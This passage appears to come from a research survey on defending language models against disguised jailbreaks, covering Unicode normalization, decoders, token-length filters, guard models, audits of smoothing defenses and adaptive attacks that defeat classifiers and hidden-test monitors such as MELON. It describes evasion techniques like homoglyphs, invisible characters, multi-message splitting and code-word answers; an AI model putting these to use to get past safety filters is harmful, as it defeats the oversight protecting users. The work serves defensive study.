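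More capable models can widen the gap. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) tested several models in August and September 2025. Models better at working out what a disguised request meant could also be more likely to act on it, though Schwarz found exceptions.

Unlike a script interpreter, a language model may never produce decoded text that a scanner could read, so the defender has to work out which encoding the attacker used and supply the decoder.

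### Canonicalizing one word

Suppose a filter receives the word "cocoa" with four changes. The first letter is a full-width c, the second is a Cyrillic о, and the fourth has an accent. An invisible character, shown here as ▯, comes before the last letter.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Word received | ｃоcó▯a |
| Compatibility normalization | cоcó▯a |
| Lookalike letters replaced | cocó▯a |
| Accents removed | coco▯a |
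| Invisible characters removed | cocoa |

The first step uses compatibility equivalence, the looser of Unicode's two kinds of equivalence. It treats a full-width c as a version of the ordinary c, but still treats a Cyrillic о and a Latin o as different letters. *Data interference* (2025), a study of how such look-alike characters distort collections of text, calls them homoglyphs.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested compatibility normalization against homoglyphs meant to fool a detector of AI-written text. The attack succeeded 41% of the time both before and after normalization. The detector was poor, labeling 76.3% of human-written abstracts as machine-generated, but that hardly matters here because normalization left the attacker's letters in place.

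The second step therefore needs a separate confusables table, which lists lookalike characters and the letters that should replace them. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which also detects AI-written text, uses a table that covers Cyrillic, Greek, full-width and decorative letters. Its pipeline replaces these first, then simplifies quotation marks and dashes, removes accents, deletes all Unicode format characters, and collapses repeated spaces.

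Wang and colleagues had retrained their classifier on normalized source code, but *DeBERTa-ConPara* found that normalizing training text erased disguises the detector could have learned from. The final version trains the detector on raw text and normalizes text only when the detector is in use.

### Repeating until nothing changes

A single pass through the normalization steps may not be enough, because a later step can produce text that an earlier step would have changed. For example, removing the accent from a Cyrillic ё leaves a Cyrillic е, which looks like a Latin e. If the step that replaces lookalikes has already run, and its confusables table lists only the plain letter, the Cyrillic е stays in the prompt.

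*Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, describes a similar problem in the programming language Java, which stores some characters as two halves. Deleting an invisible character can join two leftover halves into a new invisible character. The guide recommends repeating the cleaning until a pass changes nothing.

Nested encodings need repeated decoding, just as nested packing needed repeated unpacking in Christodorescu and colleagues' normalizer. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) examined an input scanner for AI agents that make payments. Without a decoder, the scanner recognized instructions containing lookalike letters or invisible characters, but not those in Base64 or URL encoding. The paper proposes running every decoder repeatedly and scanning the result at each level, but did not test nested encodings.

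Repeated decoding has to end, as Walenstein and colleagues required of their rewriting rules. Decoding Base64 always shortens the text, so it can't continue forever. Reversing the letters doesn't shorten the text, and doing it twice restores the input, so a decoder that always reversed text would never finish. The decoder must therefore test whether each result looks more like language than the text it started with.

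A usable decoder also has to check that its output is readable, because ordinary words can be valid Base64. "Door", for example, decodes to three meaningless bytes. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) gives a detection rule that any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet satisfy, and almost every English sentence contains such a sequence. The researchers reported that their guard caught all the Base64 attacks in their tests, and that preprocessing took less than 0.1 milliseconds. Without decoding, these prompts resembled harmless ones in the numerical form their classifier used.

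### Damage to ordinary text

Each cleaning step can harm legitimate users. Removing accents turns "résumé" into "resume", and a confusables table can turn the Russian word сор, meaning "litter", into the English "cop". Applying the table only to words that mix alphabets would protect Russian words but miss words written entirely in lookalikes.

Invisible characters also have legitimate uses. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) warns that deleting all of them would damage emoji that combine several symbols and Indic scripts, which use some to control how letters join. It recommends targeting the patterns that hidden messages use. AWS notes that its cleaning routine turns the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags, which seems a minor loss for most applications.

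Graves also measured how often models follow invisible instructions. Each of 30 trivia questions contained a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all since surpassed, followed the instruction in 0.1–16.9% of cases without tools and in 1.6–71.2% of cases with a tool for running Python code.

The highest compliance rates occurred only when the prompt included a hint about the hidden text. Without a hint, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time without the tool, or more than 11% with it. Even so, a model that can run code may decode text it could not decode unaided, so the defender has to match the combined abilities of the model and its tools.

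A filter can limit the damage by normalizing a copy of the prompt and comparing it with the original. If normalization changes three letters of an otherwise English sentence from Cyrillic to Latin, that difference is suspicious, even though neither version alone may look harmful. A sentence written entirely in Russian will also change, but needn't cause alarm. A difference is a better reason to check a prompt more closely than to block it, since people on social media often use lookalike letters for decoration.

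Decoded text can still be unsafe after the comparison, and Schwarz recommends treating it as untrusted until a classifier has judged it again. If a defense inspects only a copy of the prompt, the target model still receives any hidden characters in the original. Replacing the prompt with a cleaned version is reasonable when this removes only invisible characters that the user's language doesn't need, but decoding every Base64 string would change the very text a programmer might be asking about.

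### Decoders for three known encodings

Yang and colleagues built a guard called DecipherGuard, which tries to recover the plain English before Llama Guard judges the prompt:

1. Try to decode the prompt as Base64.
2. If that fails, identify the language, and translate the prompt into English if it is in Zulu.
3. Otherwise, try each possible shift of the alphabet until a language detector recognizes English.

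The researchers also fine-tuned Llama Guard to recognize jailbreaks by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest unchanged. They applied ten kinds of attack to 1,879 harmful requests, which gave 18,790 jailbreaks, and used 5% of these for training and 80% for the final test. Three of the ten attacks were the encodings that the decoder handles.

DecipherGuard blocked 98.7% of the Base64 prompts, 84.9% of those in the Caesar cipher and 76.3% of those in Zulu. These are large improvements on Llama Guard's original rates. Across all ten attacks, however, fine-tuning contributed far more than decoding:

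| Version | Jailbreaks blocked |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 57.65% |
| Llama Guard with decoder | 76.23% |
| Fine-tuned Llama Guard | 92.31% |
| Fine-tuned Llama Guard with decoder | 94.05% |

The decoder added 18.6 points to the original guard but only 1.7 to the fine-tuned one. Slightly different totals in the paper's introduction put the fine-tuned guard's gain at 0.4 points.

One possible reason is that fine-tuning taught the guard to treat encoded text itself as unsafe. The training examples included harmful prompts in all three encodings. The researchers took the 2,000 safe prompts from a set of ordinary instructions and did not encode them. Their reported combined score implies a false positive rate of about 1% on these prompts, but it doesn't show how the guard treats a harmless message in Zulu or Base64.

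The decoder added about 38 milliseconds to each check, a modest increase of 11%, and nearly all of that time went to trying the alphabet shifts. But each additional encoding needs its own decoder, and the tests included only encodings that DecipherGuard was designed to decode.

### Detecting an encoding without decoding it

A filter can also reject encoded text without decoding it. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses token length to detect such text. Tokenizers merge only frequent sequences of characters, so encoded text usually breaks into many short tokens. In one example, a 613-character English passage took 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token, while the same passage in a Caesar cipher took 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters per token.

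The filter flags any prompt whose average falls below a threshold. The researchers applied five encodings to about 20,000 English prompts and chose a threshold between 2.69 and 2.92 for each of four tokenizers. The filter distinguished encoded from ordinary prompts with at least 99.1% accuracy in every test. Perplexity alone did not separate the two groups clearly. The filter needs almost no extra computation, because the model has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

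These results apply to English prompts that are either entirely encoded or not encoded at all. Chinese and Arabic text can also have few characters per token, so the researchers proposed using a second tokenizer to identify such languages, but they didn't examine encoded text in them. They suggested checking a few tokens at a time in prompts that mix ordinary and encoded text, but gave only an illustration. The filter also doesn't distinguish harmful uses of encoding from legitimate ones, so on a service where programmers often paste encoded data, it would block many legitimate requests unless it sent them to a decoder instead.

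### Judging decoded text while the target receives the original

A general model can decode forms that nobody has written a program to decode. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The target model first transcribes any text in an image and briefly describes the rest. It then restates the request in one or two plain sentences, under instructions not to answer it. If a guard approves the restatement, the target answers the original input.

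The researchers tested five guards and two target models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They disguised 100 harmful requests in eleven ways, five using text and six using images. Because an attacker can try several disguises, they counted a request as successful if any of them worked:

ASR = (1/|B|) Σ maxₐ sₐ(b),

where the sum runs over all requests b in the set B, and sₐ(b) is 1 if attack a succeeds on request b and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the attacks instead would have given a figure about a quarter as high.

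They also measured refusals on a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, so the refusal rates below are higher than ordinary users would experience. The table gives results for two guards with Qwen2.5-VL as the target.

| Guard | Text judged | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 89% | 25.8% |
| WildGuard | Original only | 77% | 48.2% |
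| WildGuard | Decoded only | 68% | 62.3% |
| WildGuard | Decoded and undecoded | 43% | 83.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Original only | 66% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Decoded only | 78% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Decoded and undecoded | 49% | 35.5% |

For images, "undecoded" means the transcript before the model restates it. For all five guards and both targets, judging both versions lowered attack success but raised refusals of harmless prompts. Each of the 30 combinations of guard, target and text judged either left attack success above 40% or refused at least 70% of the harmless prompts.

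Decoding alone made Llama Guard worse because it removed useful evidence. One attack wrote harmful requests as programming tasks. Llama Guard blocked 94% of these prompts as written, but only 21% after the model had restated them in prose. This supports also checking the undecoded text, even when the decoded version is readable.

Zhang and colleagues separately measured how much transcription and restatement each contributed against the image attacks. Four of the guards couldn't read images. With a transcript, WildGuard blocked 92% of the attacks, up from 9%, but it also blocked 69% of the harmless images, up from none. Given the decoded restatement instead, it blocked about 69% of the attacks and 48% of the harmless images. Most of the protection came from giving the guard text it had lacked, and the short restatement left out some of that text.

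The guard approves a summary, but the target acts on the full input. This is a version of the interpretation conflict found in every defense that inspects a copy of the input. Passing only the summary to the target would remove the mismatch, but one or two sentences can't replace a document or picture that an ordinary user wants analyzed.

Combining this guard with Ji and colleagues' semantic smoothing reduced the attack success rate to 30%, the lowest in the study, but the system refused 84% of harmless prompts. The researchers tested that combination with only one guard and one target model. Larger models might decode more accurately, so a better version may still be possible.

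### Guards that can't read a text and guards that pass it

A guard may pass an encoded request because it failed to interpret it, or it may identify the content and still return "safe". Many of the same researchers tried to separate these cases in *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, September 2026), which tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in 19 disguises.

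The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a guard's internal activations, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in plain text. They then applied it to encoded requests without retraining. If the probe classified a request as harmful but the guard returned "safe", they counted the request as understood but not blocked.

At first, a standard significance test misleadingly suggested that the probe could measure understanding for 17 of the 19 disguises on Llama Guard and 12 on WildGuard. Harmful and harmless requests differed in length, and encoding preserved that difference, so the probe could succeed without understanding the content. It could also recognize individual requests from its training data.

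Zhang and colleagues added three controls. They compared requests of similar length, required better results than those for disguises the guard's underlying model could not decode, and tested the probe on requests it had not been trained on. Only three disguises remained measurable on Llama Guard and four on WildGuard. A later check removed one of the four.

The probe's largest apparent finding was that Llama Guard understood but allowed 77 of 100 requests written in a Caesar cipher. The controls eliminated this finding. The model Llama Guard is based on could not decode the cipher at all, so the probe was probably responding to other features of the text.

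The clearest remaining cases involved invisible characters. Both guards blocked most of these requests, but Llama Guard apparently understood and passed about 8 in 100, and WildGuard about 7. For true ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 in 100. The researchers call the cipher cases unmeasured because the probe's failure to find harmful content does not prove that the guard failed to understand it.

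They argue that the two failures need opposite remedies. More training on verdicts could help a guard that understands a request but allows it, while a guard that can't read the text would need to get better at decoding. This is true of changes to the guard itself, but where an exact decoder exists, preprocessing could help in both cases, because the guard would receive the plain request, which it usually blocks.

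Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful requests written in full-width letters, and WildGuard blocked none. Compatibility normalization would convert those letters to their ordinary forms before WildGuard classified the request. The study didn't test this fix, but it would take almost no computation.

### Four ways around a layered defense

Competitions show which disguises people choose when they face several filters at once. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), sorts successful attacks from a 2024 contest into four classes: code-oriented attacks, character encoding, word splitting and contextual misdirection. The defenses combined instructions to the model with Python filters and language-model filters.

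Maloyan names input normalization and context-isolated system instructions as the countermeasures. Normalization could plausibly address the first three classes, since each changes the form of the request. Contextual misdirection instead changes how the model interprets the request, so normalization has no standard spelling to restore.

The thesis reports that a multi-layer defense reduced attack success from 90% to 15–25%. That result covers several layers together, so it isn't evidence that normalization defeats any of the three classes. Other studies suggest that some of the classes are much harder to defeat than others.

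Character encoding is the easiest to reverse, because each code stands for a known character. A filter that rejoins split words has to determine which pieces belong together, and it can change harmless text. The payment scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* only partly detected identifiers that an attacker had divided between fields.

Code is harder still to decode, because a request may appear only as the result of running a program, and no method can predict the output of every program. In *Blind, Not Weak*, restating the programming tasks in prose barely changed WildGuard's block rate, which went from 28% to 27%.

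### Why a fast filter cannot catch every disguise

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on what adding decoders can achieve. They showed that for any program G that writes a wide variety of innocent prompts, there are a language model M′ and an attacker's program G′, about as fast as G, whose prompts can make M′ produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than M′ can distinguish these prompts from the ones G writes.

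The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. In the standard version, the creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n and picks a number r. The solution is

f(n, r) = r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r, take the remainder and repeat this t times. As far as cryptographers know, extra processors can't shorten the sequence.

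The creator can use the primes to take a shortcut. Suppose n is 33, the product of 3 and 11, with r = 2 and t = 10. Solving the puzzle takes ten squarings and gives 16. The creator instead calculates 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and divides by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20, which leaves a remainder of 4. The answer is then 2⁴, again 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can recover them from n in a reasonable time.

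The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key, then hides both the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt. A language model normally chooses at random among likely next words. G′ instead makes those choices with bits from the puzzle and the encrypted request, which look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle. M′ recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't detect the hidden request.

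The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
- The filter must be much faster than the model. A filter with as much time as M′ could solve the puzzle too.
- M′ must be a specially constructed model that looks for hidden requests and decrypts them.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that M′ behaves in a contrived way. They prove that no general recipe for fast filters can protect every possible model, but they don't show that a particular commercial model can be attacked this way. Researchers have since demonstrated the underlying weakness in deployed filters, according to *Unread or Unenforced?*.

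A fast filter cannot distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones, so if it blocked most of the attacker's prompts, it would also block most innocent ones. Accepting a few false alarms, as Spinellis suggested for virus scanners, would therefore not help.

Using the target model as the decoder avoids the theorem's limit on filters that are faster than the model, but it adds calls to the target. The guard in *Blind, Not Weak* made 2.2 times as many of these calls as a guard without decoding. Ball and colleagues also object that a filter as powerful as the model needs safeguards of its own. They proved that even a filter slower than the model can fail if the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

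Rewriting prompts instead of rejecting them does not fully avoid the problem. A related theorem shows that if a filter is limited to certain kinds of edit, and a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in a model's text) can survive those edits, then an attacker can hide a request that survives them too. The theorem doesn't cover filters that rewrite prompts too heavily for any watermark to survive, but such filters are also more likely to change what an ordinary user meant.

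## Fluent jailbreaks and tests by adaptive attackers, 2023 to 2026

Perplexity filters, random edits and decoders all depend on a prompt having an unusual form. An attacker stopped by one of these defenses can switch to a semantic jailbreak, which has an ordinary form. The order of events only partly supports the idea that filters pushed attackers from unreadable suffixes to fluent prompts.

### Role-play came before the suffix

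*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 papers on jailbreaks by the date each first appeared. Wei and colleagues' paper on competing objectives appeared on July 5, 2023, and Zou and colleagues' suffix attack on July 27. Wei and colleagues took some of their test prompts from a website where users shared jailbreaks, so people were already writing role-play prompts before the suffix attack appeared. Perplexity filters for prompts followed about a month after that attack. Attackers who turned to role-play when they met such a filter were returning to an older method that had never stopped working.

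The suffix attack added automation to jailbreaking, and AutoDAN and PAIR, which both appeared in October 2023, soon automated fluent attacks too. AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreaks and uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the versions that work best. PAIR uses one language model to attack another and, according to its paper, succeeds within about twenty queries, far fewer than the suffix search needs. It also needs no access to the target's parameters. Attackers therefore had good reasons to prefer fluent prompts even when the target had no filter.

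AutoDAN and PAIR worked very well on some models and poorly on others. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both attacks on 417 harmful requests. Without any filter, AutoDAN succeeded on 98% of requests to Mistral-7B and 6% of requests to Llama 3.1, while PAIR succeeded on 94% and 16%, respectively. PAIR also succeeded on 54% of requests to GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three.

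Research on unreadable strings also continued. Chang and colleagues list at least three papers from 2024 that improved gradient-guided searches. Attackers may have used different methods from those that researchers published.

In a more direct comparison, Nasr and colleagues attacked models protected by three defenses that add instructions to the prompt, and the same models without them. They saw no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that succeeded. If the defenses had pushed attackers toward other methods, the successful attacks should have changed. None of the three was a perplexity filter, so the result may not hold for those filters.

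On this evidence, suffix filters blocked a recent attack method but not the older ones. It is hard to establish whether they also caused a shift toward fluent prompts, but this makes little difference to a defender because fluent prompts would have existed anyway.

### Five defenses against 100 public prompts

*Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit from August 2026, tested input-side defenses against semantic jailbreaks. The researchers collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit and Discord, and included some of their own. They ran the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers, and three people checked a sample of its judgments.

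The researchers strengthened the design by writing down, before looking at the results, what each defense assumes about attacks and what pattern the data should show if semantic jailbreaks violate that assumption. For example, they predicted that deleting more of the prompt in erase-and-check would make no difference.

Five of the defenses examine one prompt at a time. The only unfamiliar one is self-denoised smoothing, which hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill in the gaps, and takes a vote over seven versions. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded.

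| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

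No defense changed the mean by more than 2.7 points. But four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a defense, so only the results for Granite and Phi-4 can show whether the defenses offer protection. The researchers' advice to choose a well-trained model before worrying about defenses seems sound for prompts like these, though developers may have trained the four resistant models on the same public jailbreaks.

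None of the attacks was adaptive. This matters less than usual because the researchers were looking for failures, and a defense that can't stop prompts copied from Reddit won't do better against an attacker who has studied it.

### A filter that flagged nothing

The perplexity column needs a closer look. The perplexity detector never fired in 3,000 records, yet success on Phi-4 fell from 24% to 11%.

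The 3,000 records come from running 100 prompts on six models at five thresholds, or 500 records per model. The column pools all five thresholds, so Phi-4's 11% means 55 successes in 500, and DeepSeek's 1.2% means 6. If the researchers had generated and judged one answer per prompt and changed only the threshold, each success would have counted five times, and every total would be a multiple of five. DeepSeek's total is not, so some answers or verdicts must have differed between runs.

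The filter also includes a rule based on a ratio of tokens, which the paper doesn't explain. This rule removed 803 of the 3,000 records and may account for some of the drop on Phi-4. It can't account for the rise on Gemma, from 0 successes in 100 to 25 in 500, because a filter that either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged can't make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse. Chance is also a poor explanation. If Gemma complied with 5% of these prompts on average, the probability of no successes in the undefended run would be at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The settings or the judge's behavior may have changed between the two runs.

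This weakens the audit's claim that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe by raising attack success from 24% to 38%. The researchers report a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about 3% of the time. But the same test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the perplexity filter, where successful attacks fell from 24 to 11 in 100 even though the filter did nothing. A shift of 13 or 14 points on Phi-4 is therefore poor evidence that any defense helped or harmed.

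Hong and colleagues compared responses to the same requests with and without defenses and found cases where a defense turned a safe answer into a harmful one. Their audit isn't large or consistent enough to measure how often that happens.

The largest change in the table was on Granite, where self-denoised smoothing halved the attack success rate from 56% to 28%. This change was twice as large as the unexplained one on Phi-4. The researchers suggest that hiding words sometimes removed enough of the role-play to expose the request. They also argue that a model can usually restore the missing words of a role-play prompt from the rest, which would explain why Phi-4 didn't benefit. The figures exclude 43 of the 600 runs across all six models, which ended in errors. Someone should repeat this test before dismissing the method.

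The results for erase-and-check are odd too. Success was 13.16% whether the defense deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The researchers take this as confirming their prediction, but an exact tie is surprising if the models generated new answers each time. They also count 91 jailbreaks as missed even though every shortened version came out unsafe, and under Kumar and colleagues' rule, one unsafe version is enough to reject a prompt.

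The audit's logical argument is stronger than its measurements. Semantic smoothing rewrites a prompt while keeping its meaning, but in a semantic jailbreak the attack is in the meaning. A faithful rewrite of the retired detective's letter still contains the request for the end of the case. A rewrite that changes the meaning might drop that request, but it would also drop requests from honest users.

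### Spreading a request over several messages

A reader could ask the publisher's chatbot which characters had a key to the library, then which of those have an alibi, and continue until only the murderer remains. Each question is fluent and harmless on its own, so a preprocessor that handles one message at a time has nothing to normalize.

The sixth defense in *Breaking the Assumptions*, a sequential monitor, reads the whole conversation after each message. The researchers gave it a stopping rule called CUSUM, which keeps a running total

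Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ),

where ℓᵢ is positive if message i looks more typical of a harmful conversation than of a harmless one, and negative otherwise. The monitor halts the conversation when the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 2, four messages that each score 0.6 bring the total to 2.4 and trigger an alarm. Messages that score −0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.9 leave it at only 1.0. Statisticians have proved that this rule detects a change about as fast as possible for a given rate of false alarms, provided that scores rise on average once the attack begins.

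In the tests, they apparently didn't rise. When the researchers split requests over four messages, 42.1% of 6,000 conversations ended in a jailbreak. DeepSeek, which had refused all single-message attacks, was jailbroken 75.7% of the time, and OLMo was jailbroken 5% of the time. The monitor flagged only 12.1% of the successful attacks and 15.1% of the other conversations.

The researchers count the second group as false alarms. But the other conversations seem to have been failed attacks, and if so, some of those alarms were justified. Half of the runs used a scorer that only looks for keywords, and the published figures combine the two halves. The researchers also didn't run the split requests without the monitor, so the test can't show whether the monitor prevented anything. It does show that a model's refusal of single prompts poorly predicts how it handles a series of them.

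### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

The audit's attackers didn't know which defense they faced. Nasr and colleagues gave theirs every chance to find out. They used four kinds of attack, and all of them repeat the same loop of proposing prompts, scoring the results, keeping the best and adjusting the next proposals:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose tokens, as the suffix search does.
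- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it for those that come closer to working.
- Search attacks use a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests the changes.
- Human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants.

For each defense, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work. The table lists the best success rates they reported for their automated attacks.

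| What the defense does | Defense | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Classifies text as safe or unsafe | Protect AI Detector | Over 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Over 90% |
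| | Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a test hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

The hidden tests rely on the attacker not knowing about them. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign that the model followed instructions in the text. MELON runs the model a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions as before. Once the attackers knew about the second run, they wrote injections that caused no suspicious actions during it.

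In 2023, Jain and colleagues asked whether much better search programs for text were possible. These results suggest they are, though the improvement came from using language models to write attacks. Nasr and colleagues still found gradient attacks on text unreliable. They didn't try to measure how much computation a successful attack requires, so that remains in dispute.

People did better than the programs. On a selected set of defenses and tasks, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't mean that a typical person would beat it, but a defender on the open internet also faces hundreds of people.

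### Do the results apply to preprocessing?

None of the twelve defenses is a paraphraser, a perplexity filter or a decoder. The closest are the four classifiers, which can reject an input before the model acts on it, and Spotlighting, which marks parts of the input to help the model tell them apart. Ten of the twelve tests used prompt injections, and only the tests of RPO and Circuit Breakers used jailbreaks.

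The conclusion applies easily to perplexity filters because the search and reinforcement learning attacks produced ordinary sentences. One published example asks for content for a spy thriller, and another presents the attacker's task as a routine step that the user's own task requires. A filter that detects improbable text has no basis for flagging either.

The effect of paraphrasing is less certain. The same examples work because of their meaning, so a faithful paraphrase would probably work too. But Shi and colleagues' tests on Gemini showed that some fluent attacks depend on their exact wording, and Ji and colleagues' semantic smoothing stopped more than half of the PAIR and AutoDAN attacks aimed at it. The programs that Nasr and colleagues used would likely do better than PAIR and AutoDAN against such a defense, though nobody has shown by how much.

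The results provide the least evidence about decoding. An attacker can always stop using lookalike letters, but this doesn't make a filter that reverses them any less effective against prompts that contain them. If a normalizer is exact, an attacker may be unable to adapt within the class of attacks it reverses and have to use a different class.

The classifier results are also limited because the search attack received each classifier's confidence score as well as its verdict. An attacker can use the score to see whether a change helped even when the prompt remains blocked, but a company can withhold it. The competition's participants nevertheless produced 123 successful injections against the classifiers in its strictest setting. Nasr and colleagues still consider such filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

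### When adapting makes an attack worse

Changing a jailbreak prompt to get past a defense may also stop the prompt from working on the model. Chang and colleagues report a case of this. Their defense, GuardrailAgent, works somewhat like an antivirus scanner with a signature database. It stores about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts, 900 harmful answers and summaries of 30 research papers. A language model compares each incoming prompt first with the stored prompts and then with the summarized strategies. If the prompt passes, GuardrailAgent compares the target model's answer with the stored answers. When it catches an attack only at this last stage, it adds the prompt to the database.

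GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of the jailbreaks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, a small older model chosen for its weak safeguards. AutoDAN's prompts looked varied but kept giving the same instruction, so GuardrailAgent caught all of them. PAIR's prompts differed more in meaning, and it caught 70–77% of them, depending on the target.

To test an adaptive attacker, the researchers had a language model replace words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms until each prompt no longer resembled the stored ones or the model had made 20 attempts.

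| Outcome | Original prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all checks on the input | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Succeeded against the target | 4.9% | 1.4% |

The rewording got 16.1% of the prompts past the similarity lookup, but most of these then failed the comparison with known strategies. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rewording weakened the features that made the jailbreaks effective.

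The test exaggerates this real difficulty for attackers. The attacker adapted only to the lookup and stopped as soon as the similarity score was low enough, without checking whether the prompt still worked. A sensible attacker would keep the prompts that had already succeeded and reword only the others, so the overall success rate couldn't fall below the original 4.9%.

In a separate test, the researchers appended instructions meant to confuse GuardrailAgent itself. The most effective version lowered input-side detection from 93.1% to 85.9%, which roughly doubled the share of jailbreaks missed. They attribute the drop to damage to the original prompts, but they didn't report whether the damaged prompts still worked on the target.

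GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. In one, the user asked the model to act as a guide in Rome and plan a one-day visit. GuardrailAgent flagged it because it resembled a stored example, a request for a travel itinerary that a public collection had mislabeled as a jailbreak. Mislabeled examples like this cause errors in semantic filters. Checking the input also took 6.8 seconds on average, which is too slow for most chatbots.

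### Filters before and after the model

Most published attack success rates come from tests of models without filters. Xin and colleagues ran ten attacks against five open models and two versions of GPT-4, and had each of six filters check both the prompt and the answer where possible. They found that at least one filter could detect nearly every kind of attack.

The table shows the share of jailbreak attempts on Mistral-7B that passed each filter. The right-hand column shows the share of harmless prompts that each filter wrongly flagged. These harmless prompts covered sensitive subjects, such as the history of bomb technology, so ordinary users would see fewer false alarms.

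| Filter | AutoDAN attempts passed | PAIR attempts passed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 37% | 18% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 13% | 9% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 57% | 53% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 24% | 8% | 12% |
| o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI | 5% | 0% | 14% |

PromptGuard flagged every attack, but it also flagged every harmless prompt, so its perfect score has no practical value. Llama Guard and o3 had the best usable results, though o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per conversation. Llama Guard also detected about 96% of Crescendo attacks, in which the user starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates. A filter that reads the whole conversation can therefore stop some attacks spread over several messages, even though the audit's monitor mostly failed.

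PromptGuard performed very differently in Chang and colleagues' tests, detecting only about a third of PAIR's prompts and flagging 0.6% of harmless ones. PromptGuard can label a prompt as benign, an injection or a jailbreak, and the two teams may have counted the injection label differently. They also used different harmless prompts, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 0.6% and 100%.

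"Caught by at least one filter" is a weak standard. To benefit from it, a company would have to run several filters at once and accept the false alarms of all of them. The attackers also had no reason to evade the filters, since most of these attacks predate the test and were designed for unprotected models. Zhang and colleagues point out that a block rate doesn't show whether a filter detected the harmful content or only the style of a familiar attack. A filter that relied on style would stop working when the style changed.

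The two results are compatible. Xin and colleagues showed that filters stop most attacks that were not designed to evade them, and Nasr and colleagues broke such filters by tailoring attacks to them.

### Classifiers on prompts and answers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for filters in commercial use. Its classifiers screen only for assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

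*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that people hired to attack the system got around it. Some scattered the pieces of a request through harmless text and had the model put them together. Others got the model to answer in code words or metaphors, so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that wasn't given the prompt.

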